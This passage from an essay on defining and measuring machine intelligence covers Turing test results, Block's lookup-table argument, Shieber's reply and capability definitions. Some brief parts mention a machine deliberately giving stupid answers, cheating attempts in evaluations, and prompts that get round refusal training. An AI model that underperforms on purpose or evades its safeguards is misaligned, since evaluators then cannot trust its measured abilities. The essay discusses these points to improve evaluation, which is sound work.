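| GPT-5, persona | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
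| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, basic | 26% | 47% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

They count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. By that standard, every persona-prompted model passed with every group. They acknowledge that this criterion treats a failure to find a difference as success, so any machine could pass in a small or careless study. ELIZA's poor results, however, show that these interrogators could tell some machines from people. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt doesn't depend on this check, since both groups chose it as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person.

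Some results depended on who the judges were. With the basic prompt, Llama and GPT-4.5 were not significantly below 50% among Prolific participants, but both clearly failed among undergraduates. Jones and Bergen suggest this may be because students could test one another on shared knowledge, such as campus slang and where to have lunch. Turing did not say who should judge, so the same model with the same instructions can pass or fail depending on the judges.

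Turing's prediction sets a far lower threshold than the 50% standard. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three percentage points of that lower threshold in tests with participants recruited through Prolific.

### Longer games, another language and speech

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit. They expected the judges to do better than chance, because models learn from much less Finnish than English, and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. After 36 games, 17 judges had identified the human correctly, 16 had chosen the machine and 3 were undecided.

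The study's measure is the number of correct judgements minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total number of judgements, so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect identification. The result was 0.03, but with only 36 games, the 95% confidence interval implied by the published figures runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the top of that range, judges who always gave a verdict would be right about 68% of the time, so the result is consistent with a fairly useful ability to spot the machine.

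Games in the Finnish test lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average. A typical conversation in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games had 22 messages. Judges in the Finnish test therefore had plenty of time to think but few chances to probe, so the test does not show how a model would fare under an hour of rapid questioning.

Segersven and Henttonen's study weakens one explanation of the earlier results, that the models relied on researchers to tell them how to seem human. Jones and Bergen had written the persona themselves, and Bergen remarked in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models may be less able to work out for themselves what would make them appear human. Segersven and Henttonen instead gave ChatGPT the game description that human participants received and had it write its own role prompt. They added only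 a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's, which removed one obvious clue.

Detection was easier when the test used spoken dialogue. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified responses correctly about 73% of the time. Nine AI models averaged 45% on the same material, so replacing human judges with AI models would not yet improve the test.

Few tests have used expert judges. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between interrogators' accuracy and their reported knowledge of language models, but they had not recruited specialists in AI or psychology, and they leave that to future work. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test with a different kind of expert, rock climbers. The model used climbing slang and facts fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

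### What a pass shows

Passing the Turing test under Jones and Bergen's conditions shows that a model can take a person's place in a short typed conversation without the other party noticing. This requires a good command of language and broad everyday knowledge. ELIZA's tricks were not enough to pass.

It is harder to say whether a pass shows intelligence, because interrogators seldom tested for it. Small talk featured in 61% of the five-minute games, and questions about knowledge and reasoning in only 12%. Turing had imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic, but interrogators now suspect a witness that answers such questions too well. One correctly identified a witness as human because the witness had made an error. Several judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude or sarcastic, which reflects a mistaken view of AI systems more than any impression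 that ELIZA was clever.

The win rates would make little sense as a ranking of intelligence. Across the two five-minute groups, GPT-4o won 21% of its games and ELIZA won 23%, although GPT-4o can write essays and programs and ELIZA can only rearrange what the user types. GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73% when it received the persona, though instructions to use slang would not have doubled its intelligence.

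Jones and Bergen reply that a model cannot succeed by superficial tricks alone, since each win requires it to appear more human than an actual person, but slang can win that comparison if judges associate it with humanity, especially against a person who writes formally. In Finland, judges who relied on linguistic clues such as colloquial wording were wrong more often than right. Slang would not have kept ELIZA on topic, however, so the persona works only for a system that already converses well.

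Both research teams conclude that the test measures something narrower than Turing hoped. Jones and Bergen say it measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a participant matches the interrogator's expectations of people, which explains how a machine could beat real humans at it. Segersven and Henttonen describe it as a test of whether someone can appear to belong to a particular social world, and add that critics who dismiss this as mimicry underestimate the competence it requires. On either account, passing is evidence of some abilities that people associate with intelligence, but little evidence of abilities that the judges did not probe.

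### Removing the judge

Block therefore drops the judge from the definition. He assumes for the sake of argument that behaviourists can define a *sensible* series of replies without circularity, though he doubts that they can and notes that Turing used a judge to avoid having to try. A sensible reply need not be clever or even meaningful, since nonsense is a sensible reply to "Let's see you talk nonsense."

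Conversational intelligence then becomes "the disposition to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of verbal stimuli, "whatever they may be". Block means having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than someone else. To a first approximation, the disposition is a list, perhaps an infinite one, of conditionals:

If input i₁ occurs, the system gives output o₁.
If input i₂ occurs, the system gives output o₂.
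And so on.

Because the list includes every possible remark, the definition no longer relies on anyone to think of good questions. Human prejudice and gullibility also don't affect it, though they might lead people to reject a sensible machine because it seems odd, or to accept ELIZA because they confide in it.

The new definition still excludes intelligent people who are paralysed, or who hide their intelligence because they think it is in their interest. Block fixes this by replacing "disposition" with "capacity", which these people retain even if they don't exercise it. The resulting definition is difficult to refute with the usual objections to behaviourism. A good actor can fake pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how something without intelligence could fake intelligence perfectly in response to anything anyone might say.

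Shieber illustrates the appeal of this thought by comparing two accusations of faking. A child who coughs and stays in bed could be pretending to be ill, because illness has a hidden cause. But it makes no sense to say that a man who has chatted with you for an hour in perfect Italian is only pretending to be fluent. Supporters of the Turing test think intelligence is like fluency, but Block thinks he can describe a machine that fakes intelligence.

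### The lookup-table machine

His argument has three premises.

1. Only finitely many different conversations can fit into an hour of typing. A large team could therefore, in principle, list all those in which one party always replies sensibly.
2. A machine that stored the list and retrieved its replies from it could respond sensibly to anything an interrogator typed during that hour.
3. Such a machine would have no intelligence.

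It follows that the capacity to respond sensibly to any input is not sufficient for intelligence.

The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what one particular person would say, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

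A branching version stores each shared opening only once. Suppose an interrogator could make only ten different remarks at each turn. A three-turn conversation would need 10 replies for the first turn, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third, or 1,110 in all. A twenty-turn conversation would need more than 10²⁰. The retrieval program would be the same in both cases, and Block says even the full machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

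The machine would respond sensibly whenever someone typed to it, so it has the disposition as well as the capacity. Block concludes that no behavioural disposition or capacity is sufficient for intelligence. His own view, which he calls *psychologism*, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all.

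Block has to extend the machine beyond typing to reach a conclusion about behaviour in general. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras, sending the brain pictures made of black and white dots. At a given resolution, there are finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in an hour. If the other senses work similarly, a team could in principle prepare a lookup table for a whole robot. Block argues that nobody would deny that creatures were intelligent just because their senses were grainy, so an intelligent being can have a finite set of possible experiences in a given time.

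Behaviour can still be excellent evidence of intelligence if the conclusion is true. The conclusion also doesn't imply that any machine that has passed a Turing test works like the lookup table.

### Can the test outlast the table?

The first premise depends on a time limit, so an obvious objection is that a proper test would have none, or would end at a random moment. Block replies that a team could build a table for a test of any given length. If intelligence required unlimited conversation, no human would be intelligent either, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years.

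Linguists sometimes say that people can understand sentences of any length, ignoring limits such as boredom, memory and death. In that idealised sense we could also converse forever, while the table would run out. Block readily accepts this difference. But stating it requires separating a person's language-processing mechanisms from their memory and motivation, then imagining those mechanisms with more memory. A behaviourist can't do that without bringing internal processing back into the definition. The objection gives a good reason for preferring people to tables, but that reason depends on internal processing, which Block was trying to show his opponents they needed to consider.

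### Is the table too large to exist?

Block takes an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences and arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour-long test uses a hundred such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition he is attacking is a claim about what intelligence is. If somebody defined a triangle as any figure drawn in this book, a merely possible triangle drawn elsewhere would refute the definition. A behaviourist definition that holds only because the universe has too little storage space for such a machine has a similar problem.

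This reply is less effective against a working definition. Carnap asked only that a new concept fit most cases in which people used the old one, and a machine that can't exist is not an important exception. Block considers a defence of this kind, that the behavioural definition reconstructs the everyday idea in a way that might prove fruitful in later theories, but he objects that nobody had given any reason to expect this. The definition could still serve as a research proposal, but its supporters would have to show that it helps in building theories.

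Block also suggested that the table might be physically possible if matter were infinitely divisible, because a small space could then hold unlimited information. Shieber replies that, according to modern physics, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely matter divides. Block's more practical suggestion is to require only that the machine match real people, who misread questions, ramble and complain about the test. Such a machine could use a smaller table, a simplified vocabulary and some of ELIZA's tricks, but Block did not show that this hybrid would be small enough to build.

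### Shieber's statistical proof

Shieber accepts that a lookup-table machine is conceivable and that passing a test therefore doesn't logically entail intelligence. He proposes to weaken the entailment very slightly, using the idea of an *interactive proof* from computer science. In such a proof, a questioner becomes convinced of a claim by putting randomly chosen challenges to someone who says they can meet them. There is always some chance of error, but it quickly becomes tiny as the challenges are repeated.

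Shieber explains the reasoning with a black dartboard that has a red region of unknown size. If you throw four darts at random and three land in the red, the red region might still be small. If 75 out of 100 land there, it is very unlikely to cover less than half the board. The board represents every possible sequence of remarks, and the red region represents those to which a machine would respond sensibly. Let t_l be the fraction it must handle to count as having a general capacity, and t_s the higher fraction it must handle in a sample of k tests. If the tests are random and independent, the chance of wrongly passing a machine that lacks the capacity is less than

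e^(−ck), where c = (t_s − t_l)² / (2(1 − t_l))

With t_l = 1/2 and t_s = 3/4, c is 1/16. The chance of error is below about 1 in 500 after 100 tests and below 1 in 10²⁷ after 1,000. At these odds, we no longer need to worry seriously about a machine that produces good conversation by hitting random keys.

The table needs a further argument, because it really does have the capacity. A machine can memorise replies to a fixed sample of questions with storage that grows in proportion to the sample. To handle half of all possible questions by memory, it needs storage that grows exponentially with their length. Shieber therefore estimates how much storage there could be. He assumes one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physics recognises, multiplies by a generous figure for the size of the accessible universe, and rounds up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit of information per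 character, so a memoriser the size of the universe runs out at about

log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 670 characters,

or some 140 words. That is less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, about 800 words would be enough.

The same calculation applies to a model that people have tested. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. At 16 bits each, they occupy about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or roughly 2⁴³. A pure lookup table of that size would run out after about 43 characters of unrestricted conversation, or about nine words, so Llama could not have passed by storing a reply to everything an interrogator might say.

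Shieber's proof assumes that the questions could be anything a person might say. The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games mostly made small talk, and a far smaller lookup table could answer much of that. (The same problem arises when a model has already seen the questions in a benchmark.) For the proof to apply, an interrogator has to ask strange questions, and Jones and Bergen found that interrogators who said odd things were among the most accurate.

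Shieber also warns that the proof convinces only the person who conducts the test. Someone who reads a transcript can't know whether the judge chose the questions freely or stuck to topics the programmers had prepared. Published chatbot conversations are therefore weaker evidence than they look, even when they are genuine.

Block had already considered adding a limit on resources to the definition, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett had urged. Block replied that this would concede psychologism, since it makes intelligence depend partly on how a machine produces its answers. Shieber can accept that, because he argues that a purely behavioural test, combined with physics, can show with a negligible risk of error that a machine meets the internal condition. Block is therefore right about the definition, but Shieber is right that Block's machine gives us no practical reason to distrust a machine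 that passes a wide-ranging test. Shieber adds that some other argument might still defeat the test.

A limit on storage would not exclude every case that troubled Block. He imagined a computer that simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body, and said it was arguably unintelligent even though its storage need not explode as the conversation continues. This example is much less convincing than the lookup table, because the computer does an enormous amount of processing that depends on what the questioner says. Shieber reports that Block himself later thought he had gone too far in a similar claim about simulating a person's psychology.

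### Is the machine really unintelligent?

Most people share the judgement behind the third premise, but it needs a reason. Block's reason is that the programmers did all the thinking. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it as a reply to that exact conversation and put it on the list.

One objection is that this would make every machine unintelligent, since programmers design them all. Block replies by distinguishing a machine with stored answers from one with general methods of learning and solving problems. Designers might give a machine such methods, but what it works out with them is its own achievement, just as our intelligence is ours even if we owe it to our parents. A large language model is closer to the second kind in one respect, because nobody wrote its replies in advance. We can't tell from Block's argument whether what it learned from human writing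 amounts to the general methods he had in mind.

Block illustrates the point with a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that they are in effect playing each other. His games look brilliant, but he needs no skill at chess. Block uses the example to answer the complaint that he is merely redefining "intelligence". He says we already accept that someone's performance can be misleading if it only reflects another person's intelligence.

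Block says the table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing would be just as elementary. Echoing its programmers therefore can't be the whole explanation for its lack of intelligence. Its history explains why its answers are good, but it is unintelligent because it only looks them up.

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami rejected this diagnosis in 2005. He agreed that the machine lacks intelligence but attributed this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. One could develop this idea by pointing out that the machine does little with its words beyond typing them. It can type that it is raining, but it never looks out of the window or fetches an umbrella. A behaviourist could then explain why the machine is unintelligent without looking inside it, and would only have to give up the assumption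 that typed conversation is enough to establish intelligence.

Block's robot is the natural reply. Its table would cover what its cameras registered as well as what people said, so it could fetch an umbrella when it rained as well as talk about the weather. If the robot is still unintelligent, the reason can't be that it lacks some behaviour. But that judgement is less secure than the one about the typing machine, because we have no experience of anything that acts appropriately in every situation by looking up each movement. Someone who sides with Ben-Yami may simply say that the robot is intelligent. Block's argument is therefore stronger against definitions based on conversation than against those based on behaviour as a whole, where it depends on an intuition about a much stranger machine.

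### Martians and the charge of prejudice

Block thinks internal processing matters, but that a creature can be intelligent without processing information as we do. Requiring the same processing would revive the prejudice of the strict judge. He illustrates this with another story about Martians, who behave just as people do. Over time we learn their languages, enjoy their films and publish their articles in our journals. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. For example, people might draw inferences directly from sentences of ordinary language, while Martians first translate them into a logical notation. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians had never been intelligent.

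The Martians are compatible with psychologism because Block requires only that intelligent behaviour not come from certain kinds of processing, such as looking up every reply. It may come from many others. Similarly, someone can deny that a paper clip is alive without having a theory of life or insisting that all living things resemble people.

He says that the table lacks "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, but he wishes he could say more. Without a fuller account, researchers can use his argument to rule out a lookup table but not to decide whether a language model's processing is rich enough. Llama's size shows that it does more than retrieve whole replies. To show that it thinks, researchers would need to know how it produces its replies and which of its differences from human thought are like those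 of the Martians.

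## Capacity definitions: what a system can do, not only what it does

Block replaced dispositions with capacities in the behavioural definition of intelligence so that the definition would still cover a paralysed thinker. He also describes a machine whose programmers have made it believe that acting intelligently is not in its interest. Such a machine may answer every question stupidly, although it could answer well.

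The conditionals that specify a disposition mention only inputs and outputs. To specify a capacity, Block adds internal states:

If the system is in internal state s and input i occurs, it gives output o.

For the paralysed thinker, s includes working nerves and muscles. For the reluctant machine, it includes believing that good answers serve its interest. For a simpler machine, s might only require intact fuses. This conditional can be true of a system that is not currently in state s, which is why the paralysed thinker still has the capacity.

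Whether a system has a capacity then depends on which states may count as s. Block warns that if any possible state counts, "x can do it" means only "possibly, x does it". On that reading, Jimmy Carter, as he actually was, could bear children, because surgeons might have implanted a womb in him. Block distinguishes the capacities someone has from those they might have had. He thinks people who attribute a capacity are vague about the conditions, but not completely vague, and he doesn't specify which conditions are allowed.

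### Capacity as behaviour and capacity as mechanism

Block thinks a behaviourist can mention internal states without giving up behaviourism. The states can be physiological, such as working nerves, and the description can be so loose that it implies almost nothing about how the system thinks. The conditional for a capacity specifies when the system would produce output o, but not how it gets from input i to o. The lookup-table machine therefore has the capacity for sensible conversation in this purely behavioural sense.

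People who study minds often use a stronger definition of capacity, which requires a mechanism inside the system that produces the good results. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses "competence" in this sense. A model that had memorised a table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not add numbers outside the table. A model could be competent if it had learned a general algorithm, even one different from the algorithm people use.

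A mechanism can also be present when performance is poor. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the network had already formed a general method while memorised answers were still interfering with its results on new sums. Its scores recovered only after further training removed the memorised answers. In the mechanism sense, the network could do modular addition before it scored well. In Block's behavioural sense, someone would have to decide whether removing the memorised answers is more like restoring a capacity the network already had, as mending a fuse does, or more like giving it a new one, as implanting a womb does.

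### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, by the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), gives the example of a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing how to conjugate "swim". An English speaker who is baffled by Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the necessary knowledge.

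Blaming a failure on something other than a lack of capacity could excuse any failure, but psychologists can test the explanation by removing the suspected obstacle. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but poor control of their hands might explain that. Psychologists therefore showed them puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they knew something about gravity and had expected them to fall. A chimpanzee's vocal tract might likewise be all that keeps it from speaking, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which supports the view that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

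Firestone wants the same care in comparisons between people and machines, and uses image-recognition programs as examples. A change that people cannot see can make a program label a picture of a cat as a dog. This is weaker evidence of very different vision than it seems, because the program receives the exact digital file while people see the picture through imperfect eyes. One team looked for changes that would still fool programs after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. The altered cats looked doglike to people too, and people who saw them only for a moment called them dogs.

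Programs have also labelled meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". But they had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer that the picture showed grey bars on a swirling background. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

A fair comparison of people and programs sometimes needs different test materials for each, just as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the piece shrinks below a certain size. Programs' accuracy also dropped sharply when the pieces were chosen to suit programs. It had seemed to decline gradually when experimenters used pieces chosen to suit people.

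One difference between people and machines can't be explained by the limits of human eyesight or by a lack of labels for the machines to choose from. A team trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine performed at or near chance on a task that people find trivial. People did better despite the limits of their eyesight, and the networks had only two labels to choose between. Firestone concludes that this difference is deep. The result applies only to networks of that type and time.

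### The same problem in language models

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are quicker to doubt a language model's successes than its failures. To avoid attributing knowledge to a model, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They use the term "auxiliary factor" for anything that lowers performance but isn't part of the competence under test.

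A researcher can test whether a model tracks English grammar by asking it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results. Asking the question requires the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar, which is a separate skill from following the grammar.

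In another comparison, people outperformed models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

Some obstacles are limits on computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step as often as the experimenter chooses. In one problem, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what was too big. With the same training and the same input, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

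It is not always clear what counts as auxiliary. Language models have matched people at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet and found that performance deteriorated, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a programming tool. If counting is a separate skill, the failure is weak evidence about analogy. But someone who thinks that reasoning by analogy includes applying a pattern to an unfamiliar ordering will still count it as a failure of analogy. The chimpanzee experiment suggests that researchers could make progress by helping models with counting alone and checking whether their performance on the analogies recovers.

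### Harding and Sharadin's definition

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin try to state exactly what it means to say that a model can do a task. They start with what they believe most practitioners assume, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the way the software selects the model's output.

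They object that a system can succeed reliably by coincidence. Their example is Kevin, who seems able to tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by their condition, which happens to give the right answers. BERT, an early language model, did something similar when it judged whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on simple rules, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words, and did worse on sentences researchers had written to defeat those rules.

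They therefore add the condition that the model is "trying" to do the task, meaning that the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. A model can do a task if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. They use "trying" as shorthand and do not claim that the model has a will.

Their behavioural test for trying has two parts. The output should change when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and it should stay the same when the change is irrelevant. A model that adds should give a new answer if 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, but not if "plus" replaces the plus sign. Now tell the model to output 57 whatever you ask, and then ask for 23 + 34. It outputs 57, which is correct, but it would output 57 for 24 + 34 as well, so it was not trying to add. (The first part of the test needs a small repair. Changing 23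 + 34 to 24 + 33 matters to the task, yet the right answer is still 57.)

To evaluate a model, the tester asks it many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and measures how often the rest succeed. Discarding outputs carries the same risk as it did with METR's cheating attempts, because if a model attempts only easy questions, its success rate among attempts will overstate its ability. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about a model that attempts only a narrow range of questions.

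Their test is also purely behavioural, so it cannot distinguish between two abilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions. They accept that researchers may then have to look inside the model.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a model multiplies four-digit numbers correctly only when its prompt contains a page of instructions for long multiplication. Its answer changes when the digits change but not when the wording does, so it counts as trying to multiply, and on Harding and Sharadin's account it can. That seems right, since children also learn the method from someone else. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model can work out how to multiply, because the prompt supplied the method.

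Harding and Sharadin exclude prompts that contain the answers, because the model would only be repeating what it was given. To detect this, the tester has to change the digits in the question and leave the supplied answer alone. If the software rewrites the supplied answer to match each new question, the output will follow the question and the model will appear to be trying. A simpler safeguard is to fix the prompt before choosing the questions, since one page can explain long multiplication but can't list the products of 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers.

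Some models succeed at a task only after fine-tuning, which means training them a little further, usually on examples of one task. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model because they can find no difference in kind between fine-tuning and the earlier training. Its success therefore doesn't count as the original model's success. But if the fine-tuning took very little computation, the success is indirect evidence that the original model had the ability. They suggest using the amount of computation required as a measure of how hard the ability was to bring out.

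*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also draws a line at training, calling a capability *latent* if prompting or steering can bring it out and *absent* if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. But a developer might get the same success by putting a hundred solved examples in the prompt or by briefly training the model on them. It would be odd to call the capability latent in the first case and absent in the second. A measure of effort, like the one Harding and Sharadin suggest, handles this better than a sharp line.

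Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that chooses each piece of its output at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof, but it has hardly any capabilities. A capability therefore requires reliability, and how much depends on the task. For hate speech, a single occurrence may be enough to cause concern.

A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries is harder to classify than UNIFORM, because its rare successes may come from real attempts. *The Master Key Hypothesis* averages performance over a range of prompts and checks whether the average is significantly above a baseline. Harding and Sharadin require only that attempts reliably succeed under some conditions. If a model always succeeds with one of ten equally likely prompts and never with the other nine, its average is 10%. That is below a baseline of 50%, but the model would still meet Harding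 and Sharadin's requirement.

### Models that refuse

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, often by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training usually changes how often a model tries to do what was asked, not whether it would succeed if it tried. A cleverly worded prompt can often get round the refusal, and a little more training can undo it. Burnell and colleagues likewise distinguish what a system can do from its *propensities*, or what it tends to do, and treat both as necessary for predicting its behaviour in use.

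Perfect refusal training would be a problem for the definition. If no prompt could make a model try to produce hate speech, most people would say that it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether that conditional would have a definite truth value. They suggest amending the definition to count only actions "practically available" to the model, and they measure availability by the probability of the outputs that would carry out the action.

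The perfect refuser lacks the ability on the amended account, but Block's reluctant machine keeps its capacity, because he allows us to imagine it with a different belief about its interests. The disagreement is about how much we can imagine changing in a system before it becomes a different system. Harding and Sharadin identify a model partly by its parameters, the numbers set during training, so a change of motive that required new parameters would produce a different model.

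### What would make a capacity claim testable?

The claim that a model can succeed under some conditions is easy to confirm, because one good prompt can establish it, but very hard to refute, because someone may still find a better prompt however many have failed. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, a tester concludes that a model lacks an ability if there is no suitable set of conditions, but the tester can try only some of the possible sets. If the conditions can include unlimited help, the claim becomes trivial.

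The limit on the number of attempts can alone greatly affect whether a system succeeds. If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of success on each attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 (guessing ten true-or-false answers) | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
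| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A system that succeeds on 1% of attempts looks hopeless if it is allowed one attempt and fairly capable if it is allowed a hundred. But someone or something has to pick out the successful attempt. A program that tests software can do that without being able to write it. If recognising the right answer requires already knowing it, the person who picks it out has supplied the missing ability, and the system's success rate should be reported as 1%.

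Testers can use repeated failures to estimate an upper limit on a system's success rate. If a system fails all ten attempts, a success rate of up to about 26% is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. If it fails all of a hundred attempts, the limit falls to about 3%. These limits apply only to the prompt and tools the tester used, and the system might do much better with another prompt.

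A testable claim would have to limit the help a model gets as well as the number of attempts. For example, one could claim that a model will solve at least half of a set of test questions after two engineers have spent a week on the prompt, without seeing the questions or training the model further. The model would get up to ten attempts at each question, at a cost of no more than $5 a question, and an automatic checker would choose the answer. If the model solved only a tenth of the questions, the claim would be false. The result would not settle what the model could do after a month of engineering, which would need a separate claim.

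Stating the limits brings a capacity definition closer to an operational one, but the two still differ because the capacity claim also covers questions that weren't on the test. A system that lacks the capacity can therefore pass if the test happens to contain questions it can answer. The right limits also depend on the purpose of the assessment. Someone assessing a dangerous ability should allow as much help and as many attempts as a determined attacker could obtain. For a model that the public uses through a website, Harding and Sharadin would vary only the prompt, because users can't change anything else.

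They also think a fair comparison tests each model under the conditions in which it does best, rather than giving every model the same prompt, which may suit one model and hamper another. Nobody can be sure of having found those conditions, so in practice the fairest substitute may be to spend equal effort on each model looking for them.

### The model or the whole system?

A claim about capacity must also specify what has the capacity. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its central mathematical function, which takes text and scores each possible next fragment. They treat everything else as background conditions, including any hidden instructions and the procedure that uses the scores to choose a fragment. They admit that this division is largely a convention. They count whatever stays fixed in every evaluation as part of the model, and they treat very complex additional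 software as creating a new model.

If a filter catches every harmful text that a model produces, the model with its filter cannot produce harmful text for users, but the model on its own still can. Someone who steals the model's parameters gets the model without the filter, so a test of the filtered product would badly understate what the thief could do.

Burnell and colleagues, however, favour testing the whole system to predict how a product will perform in use, and they expect tests of the core model alone to become less informative. They also point out that the human brain has specialised modules too, so being made of parts is no reason to deny that the whole is intelligent.

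Besides the drawback that a better harness makes the same model count as more intelligent, they concede that tools can defeat the purpose of a test. If a system can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, the test measures its ability to search. They propose that the people compared with the system should at least have the same tools. That makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory, since a person using a search engine isn't showing what they remember either.

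In Block's example, a two-way radio gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is speaking at the other end, but the capacity to reply sensibly belongs to the person. A model whose harness looks up every answer would be in much the same position as the radio. This would not be true if the harness only kept the model's own notes between steps, because the model had to produce the notes.

Most harnesses fall between these. To estimate how much a harness contributes, a tester can put a weaker model into it. If the score hardly changes, the harness probably accounts for most of it. A large drop is harder to interpret, because developers may have built the harness to suit the stronger model, and the weaker one might do better with a different harness.

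## Intelligence as success across many environments

However carefully someone states the conditions, a claim that a model can do long multiplication concerns only one ability. A definition of general intelligence has to cover many tasks, and someone has to decide which tasks to include and how much each should count. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, include every task that a computer could simulate and use a mathematical rule to set the weights. (Legg is the researcher who had earlier suggested the name "artificial general intelligence".)

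Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program, and its *environment* is whatever it interacts with.

### Goals as rewards

Legg and Hutter don't want to assume that an agent understands language, so they convey its goal by rewarding it, as a trainer gives a dog a treat for doing the right thing. At each step the agent sends the environment an action, and the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number from 0 to 1. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, but it may have to win a game to earn reward in one environment and solve a puzzle in another. AI researchers call this arrangement reinforcement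 learning.

In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count can learn to make a better guess.

Let π stand for the agent and μ for the environment. The agent's value in that environment is the total reward it can expect:

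V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. Legg and Hutter require that the total reward in any environment not exceed 1. The coin game could meet this condition by giving a reward of 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guessed one head would then have a value of 0.5.

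### Why simple environments count more

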